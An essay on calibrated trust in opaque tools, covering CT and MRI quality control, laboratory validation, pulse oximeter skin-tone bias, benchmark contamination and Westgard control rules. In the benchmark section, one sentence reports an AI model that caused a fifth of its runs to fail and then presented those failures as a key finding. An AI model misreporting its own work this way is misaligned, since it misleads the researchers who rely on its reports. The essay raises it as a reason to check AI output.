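# Calibrated trust in tools that expert users cannot inspect

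## Opaque tools, reliance and calibrated trust

Calibrated trust in a tool is trust that rises and falls with the tool's reliability for the task and case at hand. The idea comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and researchers have applied it to autopilots, ships' navigation systems and factory controllers. It matters most for opaque tools, whose users cannot follow or check how the tool turns an input into an output. Medical scanners and laboratory analysers are opaque to most of the people who use them every day. Hospitals and laboratories test and inspect these machines and keep records, and doctors act on the results without studying the machinery. Scientists who use AI models in their research face a similar problem, and it is unclear how many of these routines will work for them.

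Technologists test a computed tomography (CT) scanner at the start of each day, before scanning patients. The scanner passes X-rays through the body from many angles, and reconstruction software computes a cross-sectional image from the measurements. Each point in the image has a value in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1000. To test the scanner, a technologist warms up the X-ray tube, scans a cylinder of water, marks a patch of about 400 square millimetres at the centre of the image, and records the patch's average value and its standard deviation, which measures noise. The American College of Radiology's *CT Quality Control Manual* (2017) requires the average to be within 5 HU of 0 unless the manufacturer specifies another limit. The technologist then checks the images for rings and streaks. Each of the two checks takes about five minutes, and the technologist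 can start scanning patients if the scanner passes both.

To check a scanner with a cylinder of water, a technologist has to know what water should read, but not how the reconstruction software works, which on some recent scanners is a proprietary neural network. If the reading is off, the technologist checks the cylinder and its position, repeats the scan, and calls a medical physicist if it fails again. A pass is evidence that the scale has not shifted and the noise has not grown, but only weak evidence that a faint lesion would show up, because the cylinder contains only water. A physicist tests performance on low-contrast objects separately, at least once a year.

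### Why a tool may be opaque

The technologist may never have studied image reconstruction, a gap that a textbook or a colleague could fill. The manufacturer may keep the design secret, in which case study does not help. Or nobody, including the manufacturer's engineers, may be able to follow the process. In routine use, all three leave the user in the same position, but they differ in whether the user has anyone to ask when something goes wrong.

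Checking a scanner after a change can depend heavily on information from its maker, as the American College of Radiology's accreditation guidance shows. When a hospital replaces an X-ray tube, the technologist runs the routine checks before clinical use, and the physicist evaluates the scanner in person within 30 days. For a software upgrade, the guidance lists "Maybe" under "Major Repair?", and the physicist must find out from the vendor which parameters the upgrade affects.

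Philosophers of science have mostly written about processes that nobody can follow. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process relevant to knowing its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce. On this definition, opacity is always relative to a person. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that it comes in degrees, which fits the CT suite well, where the physicist understands more of the scanner than the technologist does but less than its designers.

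Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), sets secrecy and untrained users aside and considers only the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access to a system. Creel thinks Humphreys was wrong to stress speed. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast for anyone to watch, yet a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the logs. The trouble lies in size, and in the way many simple steps combine. Creel therefore divides transparency into three kinds of knowledge, any of which a person can have without the others:

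- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program carries out, that is, of the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs. Climate models often lack it, because their builders add local software fixes that make the model work but have no basis in theory.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A programmer may know exactly which integral a program should compute and still not know that a library function handles some inputs in an unexpected way.
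- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and no amount of reading the code will reveal it.

An engineer could in principle inspect every step of a neural network's computation without discovering the rule that the network has learned. Given a new image and the network's weights (the numbers set by training), the engineer could trace the response of every artificial neuron. The engineer would then know that the network had classified the image as a tumour, but not why, or how much each neuron had contributed.

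In another of Creel's examples, people found errors without this kind of insight. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model in two standard software packages and got different results. The discrepancy led them to coding errors that the field had not noticed. Philosophers dispute whether a good record and checks like this can fully replace knowledge of the process, but a user of opaque tools often has nothing else.

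### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust in people and in machines, describes trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, which is easily confused with trust, means acting on a tool's output, whatever the user feels about the tool. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. If a patient is bleeding and there is only one scanner in the building, a technologist may use it despite having doubts about it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people do.

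Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the tool does and has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). Users of an opaque tool have little information about process. Trust based on only one kind of information can be volatile, according to research they review, while trust based on several is steadier. Someone who knows only that a tool has worked so far cannot judge whether its first bad error was a fluke. Institutions can provide some of the missing grounds for trust. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the profession's education and regulation. A scanner's accreditation gives a radiologist similar grounds.

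Users over-rely on a tool when they accept its wrong outputs and under-rely on it when they reject its correct ones. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these patterns of use misuse and disuse, terms that are still common in the field. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* over-relied on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

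Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of under-reliance. Suppose a dangerous condition occurs once in 1,000 cases, and an alarm catches every instance but also goes off in 1% of the harmless cases. Staff will then hear about ten false alarms for each true one. If they learn to ignore the alarm, they will be right about ten times out of eleven, but the remaining case may be a disaster. The designers could have foreseen this by considering how rare the condition is.

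### Why the right overall level of trust is not enough

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. A user needs to do more than learn how reliable a tool is and trust it that much, as a small example shows.

Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who knows this accepts 80 of the outputs, but picks them at random. The user's acceptance rate matches the tool's reliability exactly, but on average 16 of the 80 accepted outputs will be wrong and 16 of the 20 rejected outputs will be right. The table compares this user with three others.

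| User | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Accepts 80 with some skill | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Accepts exactly the right ones | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The random user makes 68 correct decisions and the user who accepts everything makes 80, where a correct decision means accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one. In general, if the tool is right with probability *p* and the user accepts a share *a* of its outputs at random, the chance of a correct decision is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.8 this is 0.2 + 0.6*a*, which is highest when *a* = 1.

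If accepting a wrong output does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the user should reject every output. Whatever the relative harms, either accepting everything or rejecting everything does at least as well as accepting outputs at random. The last three users in the table all accept 80 outputs, but they differ in how well they can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

Lee and See use two further terms to describe this ability. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the tool, or its state at a particular moment, instead of its long-run average. Even some specificity helps a good deal. Suppose the same tool is right in 57 of 60 routine cases and 23 of 40 unusual ones, which is again 80 in 100 overall. A user who knows this can accept the routine outputs and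 check the unusual ones by other means. If the checks are sound, 40 of them reduce the errors that get through from 20 to 3.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two other established uses in this area, and confusing them causes mistakes. Calibrated trust is a property of the user. In instrument calibration, staff compare a machine's readings with a reference of known value and correct or record the difference. A tool's confidence is calibrated if the probabilities it attaches to its answers match observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

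Any one of these can be present without the others. A scanner may read water at exactly 0 HU while a radiologist trusts it too much for a task it does badly. A model that attaches 80% confidence to every answer and is right in 80 of 100 cases has perfectly calibrated confidence, but a person who reads its scores is no better at finding the 20 wrong answers than the random user in the table.

### The vocabulary of quality assurance

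The cylinder of water in the CT suite is a phantom, a test object of known content that staff image in place of a patient. Laboratories use control materials for the same purpose, measuring these samples of known value alongside patients' samples.

Validation means showing with evidence that a tool is accurate enough for a stated use. Acceptance testing of a new scanner is narrower, since it mainly checks that the machine meets the manufacturer's specifications before it is used on patients. The physicist can also record baseline values during the testing for later comparison.

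Quality control means testing a tool repeatedly during use to check whether it still performs as it did at validation. The physicist sets action limits, and staff must act on any result outside them. The tests are largely meant to catch drift, a change in a tool's performance over time that may come from the tool, its inputs or its setting. The American College of Radiology observes that staff may notice an abrupt change during routine clinical work, but that a gradual one may take regular testing to detect.

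Quality assurance is the whole system of tests, records, training, inspection and corrective action around a tool. For CT, the College extends it to whether the patient needed the scan, whether someone interpreted it correctly, and whether the result reached the patient's doctor in time. Quality assurance can therefore fail even when the scanner passes every quality control test.

### Two kinds of AI tool

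The vocabulary of instruments fits one of the two broad kinds of AI tool in science much better than the other. This kind is a fixed model that makes one type of prediction, such as a network that takes a medical image and returns the probability of a tumour. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes such models as measurement instruments that learn. The designers of a classical instrument specify in advance, on physical grounds, how it converts an observation into a quantity, then calibrate it against known standards. A learned instrument gets this relation from training data, so what it measures depends partly on which examples its makers used. Clinicians and biologists often adopt these models without access to the full training data or systematic knowledge of how the models fail outside the setting in which their makers validated them. Still, the task is definite and the model stays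 the same until someone replaces it, so a laboratory can test how often it is right on cases with known answers.

Unlike a scientific domain model, a general language model reads papers, writes code and argues for conclusions, and it may do so as an agent, choosing its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if a language model drives it through at least one stage of research and the system, not a human, selects the next action within that stage. It treats scientific domain models, such as those for molecules and proteins, as a separate category. The two kinds can also work together. ChemCrow, one of the systems surveyed, gives a language model expert chemistry tools to use.

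It is hard to say what "right in 80 of 100 cases" would mean for an agent. Its accuracy at summarising a paper is a poor guide to its accuracy at finding a fault in a statistical analysis, and next week's request may resemble neither. But unlike a bare probability, an agent's output often includes code that a scientist can run, a derivation to follow or references to look up, so a competent user may be able to check the result even though nobody can follow the process that produced it. How much a user can check depends on what the developers disclose. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. Outsiders therefore lack what Creel calls run transparency for most of these systems.

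## Testing a tool before it is put to use

The daily scan of a water cylinder can reveal that a CT scanner has changed, but only because someone has already established how far its readings can be trusted. Hospitals and laboratories do this before they use a tool for patients. Instrument calibration checks whether the tool's outputs are right, and validation checks whether they are right enough for what the hospital or laboratory will do with them. A tool can pass one check and fail the other.

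### Instrument calibration

To calibrate a laboratory balance, a technician weighs a reference standard, such as a steel weight with a certified mass of 100.0002 g, several times at a stated temperature and humidity. If the readings average 100.0032 g, the balance reads 3.0 mg too high at that load. The technician can either adjust the balance or record the error so that users can subtract 3.0 mg from later readings.

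The correction is uncertain because the certified mass is not exact and the readings scatter. Independent uncertainties combine as the root of the sum of their squares. If the certificate gives a standard uncertainty (the standard deviation of the likely error) of 0.1 mg, and the average of the readings has one of 0.3 mg, the total is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32 mg. Laboratories usually double this figure to cover about 95% of likely errors, so the technician reports that the balance reads 3.0 mg high, give or take 0.6 mg. The reference should be better than the instrument because a reference with a third of the readings' uncertainty raises the total only about 5% above that of the readings alone, while one with equal uncertainty raises it 41%.

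The weight got its certified value in the same way, when a calibration laboratory compared it with a more accurately known weight. A national institute had compared that weight with one of its own standards, which derive from the international definition of the kilogram. A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of such comparisons links it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty for each comparison. A user who doubts the balance can follow the records back to the reference without understanding the electronics.

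A balance calibrated at 100 g may still be inaccurate at 1 g, so the technician repeats the comparison at several loads. Many medical outputs cannot be traced to a reference standard in this way. For a network that estimates the probability of a tumour, the closest equivalent to a reference weight is a set of images with answers from biopsies or a panel of radiologists. A biopsy needle can miss the lesion and radiologists can disagree, so some of the answers may be wrong, and often nobody has measured how many.

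### What a laboratory must show

US clinical laboratories work under a federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1253, which applies even when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared a test for sale and the laboratory uses it unmodified. Before reporting any patient's result, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and reportable range, and that the manufacturer's reference interval suits its own patients. For a blood potassium test, the work might go like this:

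- *Accuracy* is closeness to the true value. Staff measure samples with assigned values, or split patients' samples between the new analyser and a method they already trust, and study the differences.
- *Precision* is agreement between repeated measurements of the same sample. Staff repeat the measurement over several days, since an analyser can be steady within an hour and wander from one morning to the next.
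- *Reportable range* is the span over which the results hold good. Staff test samples near the top and bottom of the range that the manufacturer claims.
- *Reference interval* is the range of values to expect in healthy people, which doctors see printed beside the result. An interval from one population may mislead doctors who treat another.

A laboratory that modifies a cleared test or develops its own must establish these figures itself instead of confirming the manufacturer's. It must also find out the smallest amount the test can detect and which other substances interfere with it. In either case, the laboratory keeps records, which accreditation inspectors may ask to see.

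Tests done before a tool is put to use can provide quite limited evidence. To check a reference interval, laboratories commonly take samples from 20 healthy local people and accept the interval if no more than two results fall outside it. A reference interval normally covers 95% of healthy people, so a suitable one will fail this check about 7% of the time. Accepting an unsuitable interval is a more worrying mistake. The check catches gross mismatches but can miss moderate ones. If 20% of healthy local people fall outside the interval, the laboratory will still accept it about one time in five.

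Acceptance testing applies the same idea to a newly installed scanner. For a CT scanner, a medical physicist measures the radiation dose, the accuracy of the Hounsfield scale, image sharpness and the visibility of low-contrast objects, then compares the results with the specifications the hospital paid for.

Each site has reason to repeat the manufacturer's tests, because a scanner's detector can shift in transport and an installer can load the wrong settings. A children's hospital also needs good images of small bodies at low doses, which a good result on an adult-sized phantom does not guarantee. An identical scanner's excellent record at another site is evidence about the design, but it cannot rule out a fault in the new unit or show that the design suits the new site's patients.

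### How much a clean test proves

If a tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it gets all *n* independent random test cases right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a result, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*.

| Cases, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
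|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Running 300 test cases with no errors supports the claim that a tool's error rate is below about 1%. One error among the 300 would raise that bound to about 1.6%.

The 95% confidence level applies to the testing procedure. A tool with an error rate of exactly 1% would get through a 300-case test without an error about once in 20 attempts. A developer who tests ten such tools and reports only the successes has a 40% chance of at least one error-free result. Retraining one model and retesting it until it passes raises the chance of an error-free result in the same way.

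The bound also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the tool will be used on. Developers often prefer cases that are complete and easy to label. Three hundred successes on sharp images of patients with one disease put no limit on the error rate for blurred images, or for patients with two diseases.

Even a properly random sample can mislead if the errors fall mostly on one group. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases from a group that makes up 5% of patients, and never wrong elsewhere. Its overall error rate is 0.5%, so "below 1%" is true, and the tool has about a 22% chance of passing a 300-case test without an error. But only about 15 of the 300 cases will come from that group, so for its patients, an error-free test is compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

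### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip on the fingertip, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines light of different wavelengths through the finger, compares how much of each the tissue absorbs, and converts the comparison into a percentage using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to measurements on volunteers. Its readings therefore depend partly on who the volunteers were, which makes it similar to the learned instruments that Žliobaitė describes.

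Clinicians have reported false pulse oximeter readings in people with dark skin since the 1990s, according to the trade magazine Sleep Review. In 2013 the FDA advised manufacturers to include at least two darkly pigmented people in their accuracy studies, or 15% of the participants, whichever was larger. A study could have as few as ten participants, in which case two were enough.

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean square difference between the oximeter's readings and the saturation measured in arterial blood. It is typically 2 to 3% for recently cleared devices, which according to an FDA discussion paper means that about 95% of readings fall within 4 to 6 percentage points of the blood value. A single figure for all participants can hide a large error in a few of them. Suppose that readings scatter by 2 points around the true value in eight light-skinned volunteers, and by the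 same amount around a value 3.5 points too high in two dark-skinned volunteers. The root mean square error is 2.0 for the light-skinned volunteers and about 4.0 for the dark-skinned ones. For all ten it is √(0.8 × 2.0² + 0.2 × 4.0²) ≈ 2.5, which is within the typical range.

An oximeter that reads too high makes a patient with low oxygen look well. The Star Tribune reports that studies have found oximeters miss three times as many cases of low oxygen in Black patients as in white patients. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals used oximeter readings to help decide whom to admit.

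The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) would change the test. Manufacturers would lower the blood oxygen of at least 150 healthy volunteers under controlled conditions and collect at least 3,000 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. They would divide the volunteers into three groups by skin tone, with at least 25% in each. No volunteer could have taken part in the study used to create the device's calibration curve.

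The larger share of dark-skinned volunteers would not be enough to reveal the fault. In the example above, increasing it from 20% to 25% raises the overall error only from 2.5 to 2.6, which still passes. A separate criterion in the draft would reveal the fault, because it limits the difference in average error between any two skin-tone groups. The limit is 1.5 points when the true saturation is above 85%, and 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.

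Healthy volunteers in a laboratory do not represent hospital patients well. An expert panel told the FDA in 2022 that factors other than pigmentation, including poor blood flow, explain some of the difference in oximeter performance. An oximeter that met every limit in the draft might therefore do worse on a ward.

The draft is not in force, so the 2013 advice still applies, more than five years after the FDA first warned the public about the problem. The FDA put the final version on the second-tier list of its priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, published on October 1, 2026, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The agency will publish the documents on that list if resources permit.

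A recent example from sleep clinics shows why a tool has to be validated for a stated use. The clinics use oximeters to help count the interruptions in breathing that define sleep apnoea. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on a study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, which compared scoring based on oxygen readings with the events visible in airflow. The scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer of those events in Black participants than in white ones, so clinics could underestimate how severe the condition is in Black patients. A study of average error in single readings would not have measured this difference in detection.

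### Phantoms and AI reconstruction

Tests on a phantom, an object scanned in place of a patient, may not show how well AI-based image reconstruction will work on patients. Conventional reconstruction in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is largely a fixed mathematical transform that works the same way on a plastic cylinder and a human pelvis, so a physicist who measures sharpness in a phantom can expect much the same sharpness in a patient. A neural network trained on images of people produces detail that fits the patterns in those images. It may do badly on a phantom because the phantom resembles nothing in its training data, or do well on the phantom and badly on a patient with unusual anatomy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, count invented anatomical structures among the main risks of deep-learning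 reconstruction.

White, Shur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantitative image quality metrics enable resource-efficient quality control* that nobody yet knows whether conventional phantom measurements are suitable for methods trained on human data, or how sensitive these methods are to failing hardware. Their study used patients instead of phantoms. At the Royal Marsden hospital in London, 58 people had two MRI scans of the rectum in the same position. The standard scan took four to eight minutes, and the faster one, with AI reconstruction, took about one and a half to two and a half. Software compared the two images of each slice using measures such as structural similarity, and results from the first 50 patients set the normal range for each measure.

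To test whether the measures could detect a change in the software, the researchers reconstructed 20 patients' scans again. They made the noise reduction stronger, then weaker, and then added a filter that sharpens edges and smooths the image. Measures that compared the AI image with the standard one generally moved outside their normal range, while those that used a single image mostly did not, so the extra scan was useful.

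Two radiologists rated the altered images without knowing which was which. They found the weaker noise reduction and the added filter clearly worse, but saw no significant change in overall quality with the stronger noise reduction. The measures therefore detect that an image differs from the standard one, but someone still has to judge whether the difference is harmful. They also cannot identify invented anatomy. White and colleagues want radiologists to keep assessing images when a hospital first adopts such a method, and to use the measures for repeated testing afterwards. That seems right, because a network that erased a small tumour in one patient in a hundred could leave the average similarity almost unchanged.

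The study covered one hospital, one part of the body and one manufacturer's scanners. Its method is a workable substitute for the phantom, but the study does not show whether a phantom would have worked as well.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

The case for testing at each site is stronger for AI that interprets images than for scanners. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on images from outside the original source. Seventy did worse on the outside images, and about a quarter lost at least 0.10 on a performance scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues have since reported that uneven performance between institutions still limits the routine use of AI to outline organs and tumours, and that methods for predicting outcomes from image features have had little independent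 testing.

Differences in scanners and patients explain part of the loss. Another cause is underspecification, which means that the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the test data but rely on different patterns. Suppose a clinic puts a ruler in the picture whenever it photographs a suspicious mole. One model learns to recognise the shape of a malignant mole, and another learns to recognise the ruler. If the two models give the same answer on 98% of the test images, their scores can differ by at most two percentage points. But the model that learned to recognise the ruler can't identify malignant moles in a clinic that never uses rulers.

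D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models in the same way except for the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. The models for detecting diabetic eye disease scored almost identically on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Models for classifying skin conditions varied similarly in their accuracy on particular skin types.

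More test images from the original source will not show which pattern a hospital's model relies on. The hospital needs images on which models that rely on different patterns would give different results, and its own images may include some even if the developer's did not. A retrained version with the same published accuracy also needs a new local test, because it may rely on a different pattern. A replacement scanner part that meets the same specification, by contrast, will usually behave the same way.

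According to White and colleagues, a hospital's own assessment of AI reconstruction often consists of only a single study in which radiologists score a set of images. They add that such studies take a lot of work and may be subjective.

### Why a benchmark is not local validation

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed grading method. For a researcher who wants to use a model, a benchmark score is similar to a manufacturer's specification because it is evidence about the model in general, gathered on other people's tasks.

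A benchmark score is also weaker than a specification because of contamination. If the test questions or close copies were in the training data, the model may recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of fresh questions and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the benchmark. It will score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 70%. The FDA's draft guards against a similar problem by barring the volunteers who supplied an oximeter's calibration curve from the accuracy study. Outsiders can rarely inspect a language model's training data to check that the test questions were kept out.

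Even without a leak of the test, a developer can inflate a model's score by training it on tasks that resemble the benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to the test. They add that benchmarks often leave out tasks that are hard to grade, which may be the ones that matter most in research. Benchmarks can also be faulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI looked at eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

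Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. It has also tested models on its own work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics, with staff grading the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166 respectively, although Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra was ahead in math and Fable in software engineering.

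A month later Epoch tested the next versions, and this time the index predicted the results poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. A buyer relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer one leader over the other, and might well have expected both to do better.

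The 17 points are not a general measure of the two models. Averages over a few tasks are unstable. With 11 tasks, a single task that goes from full marks to zero lowers the average by nine points. The ranking can also change with the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. A biology laboratory could not safely choose a model based on either result.

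An average of 65% does not mean that 65% of the outputs were usable. In the October round, staff would have rejected or revised the work on every task. One fault would have been easy to miss in a finished report. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

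A research group can test a model with a procedure borrowed from clinical laboratories. The group picks one task, collects recent examples from its own work whose answers it knows but has not published, and decides in advance what counts as a pass. It records the exact model version and instructions, because a change in either may require a new test. People should do the grading, at least at first, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the model passes 60 randomly chosen examples without an error, the group can estimate that the model's error rate on that task is below about 5%, provided that later requests resemble the examples and the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

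Testing this way is slow and justifies only narrow uses, but Epoch has already found one. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. On the harder task of designing a graphic in Epoch's house style, the same model produced a chart cluttered with too much information.

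## Watching a tool for change while it is in use

Validation is evidence of how a tool performed when it was tested. Reagents age, X-ray tubes wear out and companies replace their software, so hospitals and laboratories keep testing a tool for as long as they use it. Readings vary from day to day even when nothing is wrong, so staff need a rule for telling ordinary variation from a real change.

### Control charts

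Suppose a laboratory that measures potassium in patients' blood buys a batch of control material large enough to last a year and measures it every day alongside the patients' samples. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, recommend at least 20 measurements on different days to estimate the mean and standard deviation (SD). If the mean is 5.00 units and the SD is 0.10, a technician draws lines on a chart at 1, 2 and 3 SD on either side of 5.00, then plots each new control result. When the control results break a rule, the laboratory stops reporting patients' results and looks for the cause.

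Twenty measurements give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a standard error of about 16%, so the laboratory revises its limits as more results come in.

After an alarm, Gruber and colleagues advise opening a fresh vial, because a second measurement of the same vial will quite likely fall inside the limits even if something is wrong. If the fresh vial also fails, staff correct the fault, perhaps by recalibrating the analyser or replacing a reagent, and run the control again. They then retest patients' samples in batches of ten, working backwards from the alarm until they reach a batch in which no result needs correcting, which is probably about when the fault began.

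A daily control can miss a temporary fault, such as a clot that blocks a pipette for three patients and clears before the next control. Control material may also react differently from fresh blood because manufacturers process it to make it last longer. A new lot of reagent can therefore shift the control result without affecting patients' results, or shift patients' results without affecting the control. Some laboratories also chart a moving average of patients' results, which avoids relying on processed material but requires better software and more statistical skill.

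### The Westgard rules

A control result can go wrong in two ways. Systematic error moves all the results in one direction, for instance after a bad calibration. Random error scatters them more widely, for instance when a pipette delivers uneven volumes. The usual rules for spotting both carry the name of James Westgard, who published them with colleagues in 1981. Westgard, in *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules*, defines the main ones, and Westgard, in *QC*, sorts them by the kind of error they catch best:

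- *1-2s:* one result is more than 2 SD from the mean. In the original scheme this is only a warning to check the other rules.
- *1-3s:* one result is more than 3 SD from the mean. This mainly catches random error, though a large systematic error will also trigger it.
- *2-2s:* two consecutive results are beyond the same 2 SD limit, which suggests systematic error.
- *R-4s:* within one run, one result is more than 2 SD above the mean and another more than 2 SD below it, which suggests random error.
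- *4-1s:* four consecutive results are beyond the same 1 SD limit, which suggests systematic error.
- *10x:* ten consecutive results are on the same side of the mean, which suggests a small but lasting systematic error.

US laboratories must measure at least two controls in each run. With two controls, a laboratory needs only a table of the normal distribution, such as the one in Westgard QC's *Power Function Graphs*, to calculate how often a rule will be wrong.

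While the method is stable, a control result falls within 2 SD of the mean 95.45% of the time. Both controls fall within that range in 91.1% of runs (0.9545²), so a laboratory that rejects every run with a control result outside it will reject 8.9% of good runs. If the laboratory runs 20 different tests this way, it has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm in each round.

If the method shifts upwards by 2 SD, the upper 2 SD limit is at the centre of the new distribution. Each of the two controls then has a 50% chance of exceeding it, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. With limits at 3 SD, the laboratory rejects only 1 − 0.9973² = 0.5% of good runs, but it catches the same shift just 1 − 0.8413² = 29% of the time.

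Combining rules gives a better trade-off between detection and false alarms. If the laboratory adds 2-2s to the 3 SD limits, it also catches the runs in which both controls land between 2 and 3 SD. After the shift, that happens in 0.3413² = 12% of runs, which raises detection from 29% to 41%. It almost never happens in a stable method. The table also adds R-4s, and 4-1s applied across two runs.

| Rules, with two controls per run | Good runs rejected | 2 SD shift caught in the first run | Caught by the end of the second run |
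|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD limits | 8.9% | 75% | 94% |
| 3 SD limits | 0.5% | 29% | 50% |
| 1-3s, 2-2s, R-4s and 4-1s | under 1% | 41% | 77% |

The combination produces few more false alarms than 3 SD limits, and in two runs it catches about as many shifts as 2 SD limits catch in one. But by then the first run's results may already have reached patients' doctors.

### How large an error matters

A shift of 2 SD may be harmless in a precise test and dangerous in an imprecise one. Laboratories therefore start from the allowable error, the largest error that would not affect a medical decision. They subtract the method's bias (its average systematic error) and divide by its SD, all as percentages, to get a number called sigma. If the allowable error is 10% and the bias is 1%, a method with an SD of 1.5% has a sigma of (10 − 1)/1.5 = 6, and one with an SD of 3% has a sigma of 3.

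Laboratories commonly aim to catch any shift that would push 5% of results past the allowable error. In a normal distribution, 5% of results lie more than 1.65 SD above the mean, so the critical shift is sigma minus 1.65. For the precise method it is 4.35 SD, and two controls with 3 SD limits will catch it 99% of the time. For the imprecise method it is 1.35 SD, and the same controls will catch it 10% of the time. Tightening the limits to 2 SD would raise that to only 45%. Westgard advises laboratories to aim for 90% detection with at most 5% false rejection. The precise method achieves this with a single simple rule, but the imprecise one needs either many more controls or replacement.

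A study at the national blood centre in Hanoi shows how much work a precise method can save. Bhatnagar, Westgard and colleagues (2024), in *Applying sigma metrics to assess quality control processes*, reviewed three months of control results for the centre's HIV, hepatitis B and hepatitis C tests. Sigma was above 10 for every test on every analyser, so the researchers chose a single rule, 1-3s with two controls per run. That rule would have produced 15 alarms instead of the 111 produced by the rules in use.

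The researchers did not establish how many of the other 96 alarms were false, although the calculations suggest most were. They also set the allowable error as the distance between the positive control and the cut-off for a positive result, so a stronger control makes sigma look better. One of them worked for the analysers' manufacturer and another for Westgard's company. Still, sigma was so high that a moderate correction would not change the choice of rule.

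### Do better rules make a better laboratory?

In 2022 a hospital laboratory in northern Italy let software choose the quality-control rules for five blood proteins that its analyser measured relatively poorly. The software mostly added rules, including 4-1s and 10x. Cristelli, Occhipinti and colleagues (2024) report in *Implementation of new Westgard rules suggested by the Westgard Advisor software* that after two months the average variation in control results was still 4.2%, and average sigma had gone from 3.75 to 3.77. They conclude that the new rules did not improve the monitoring.

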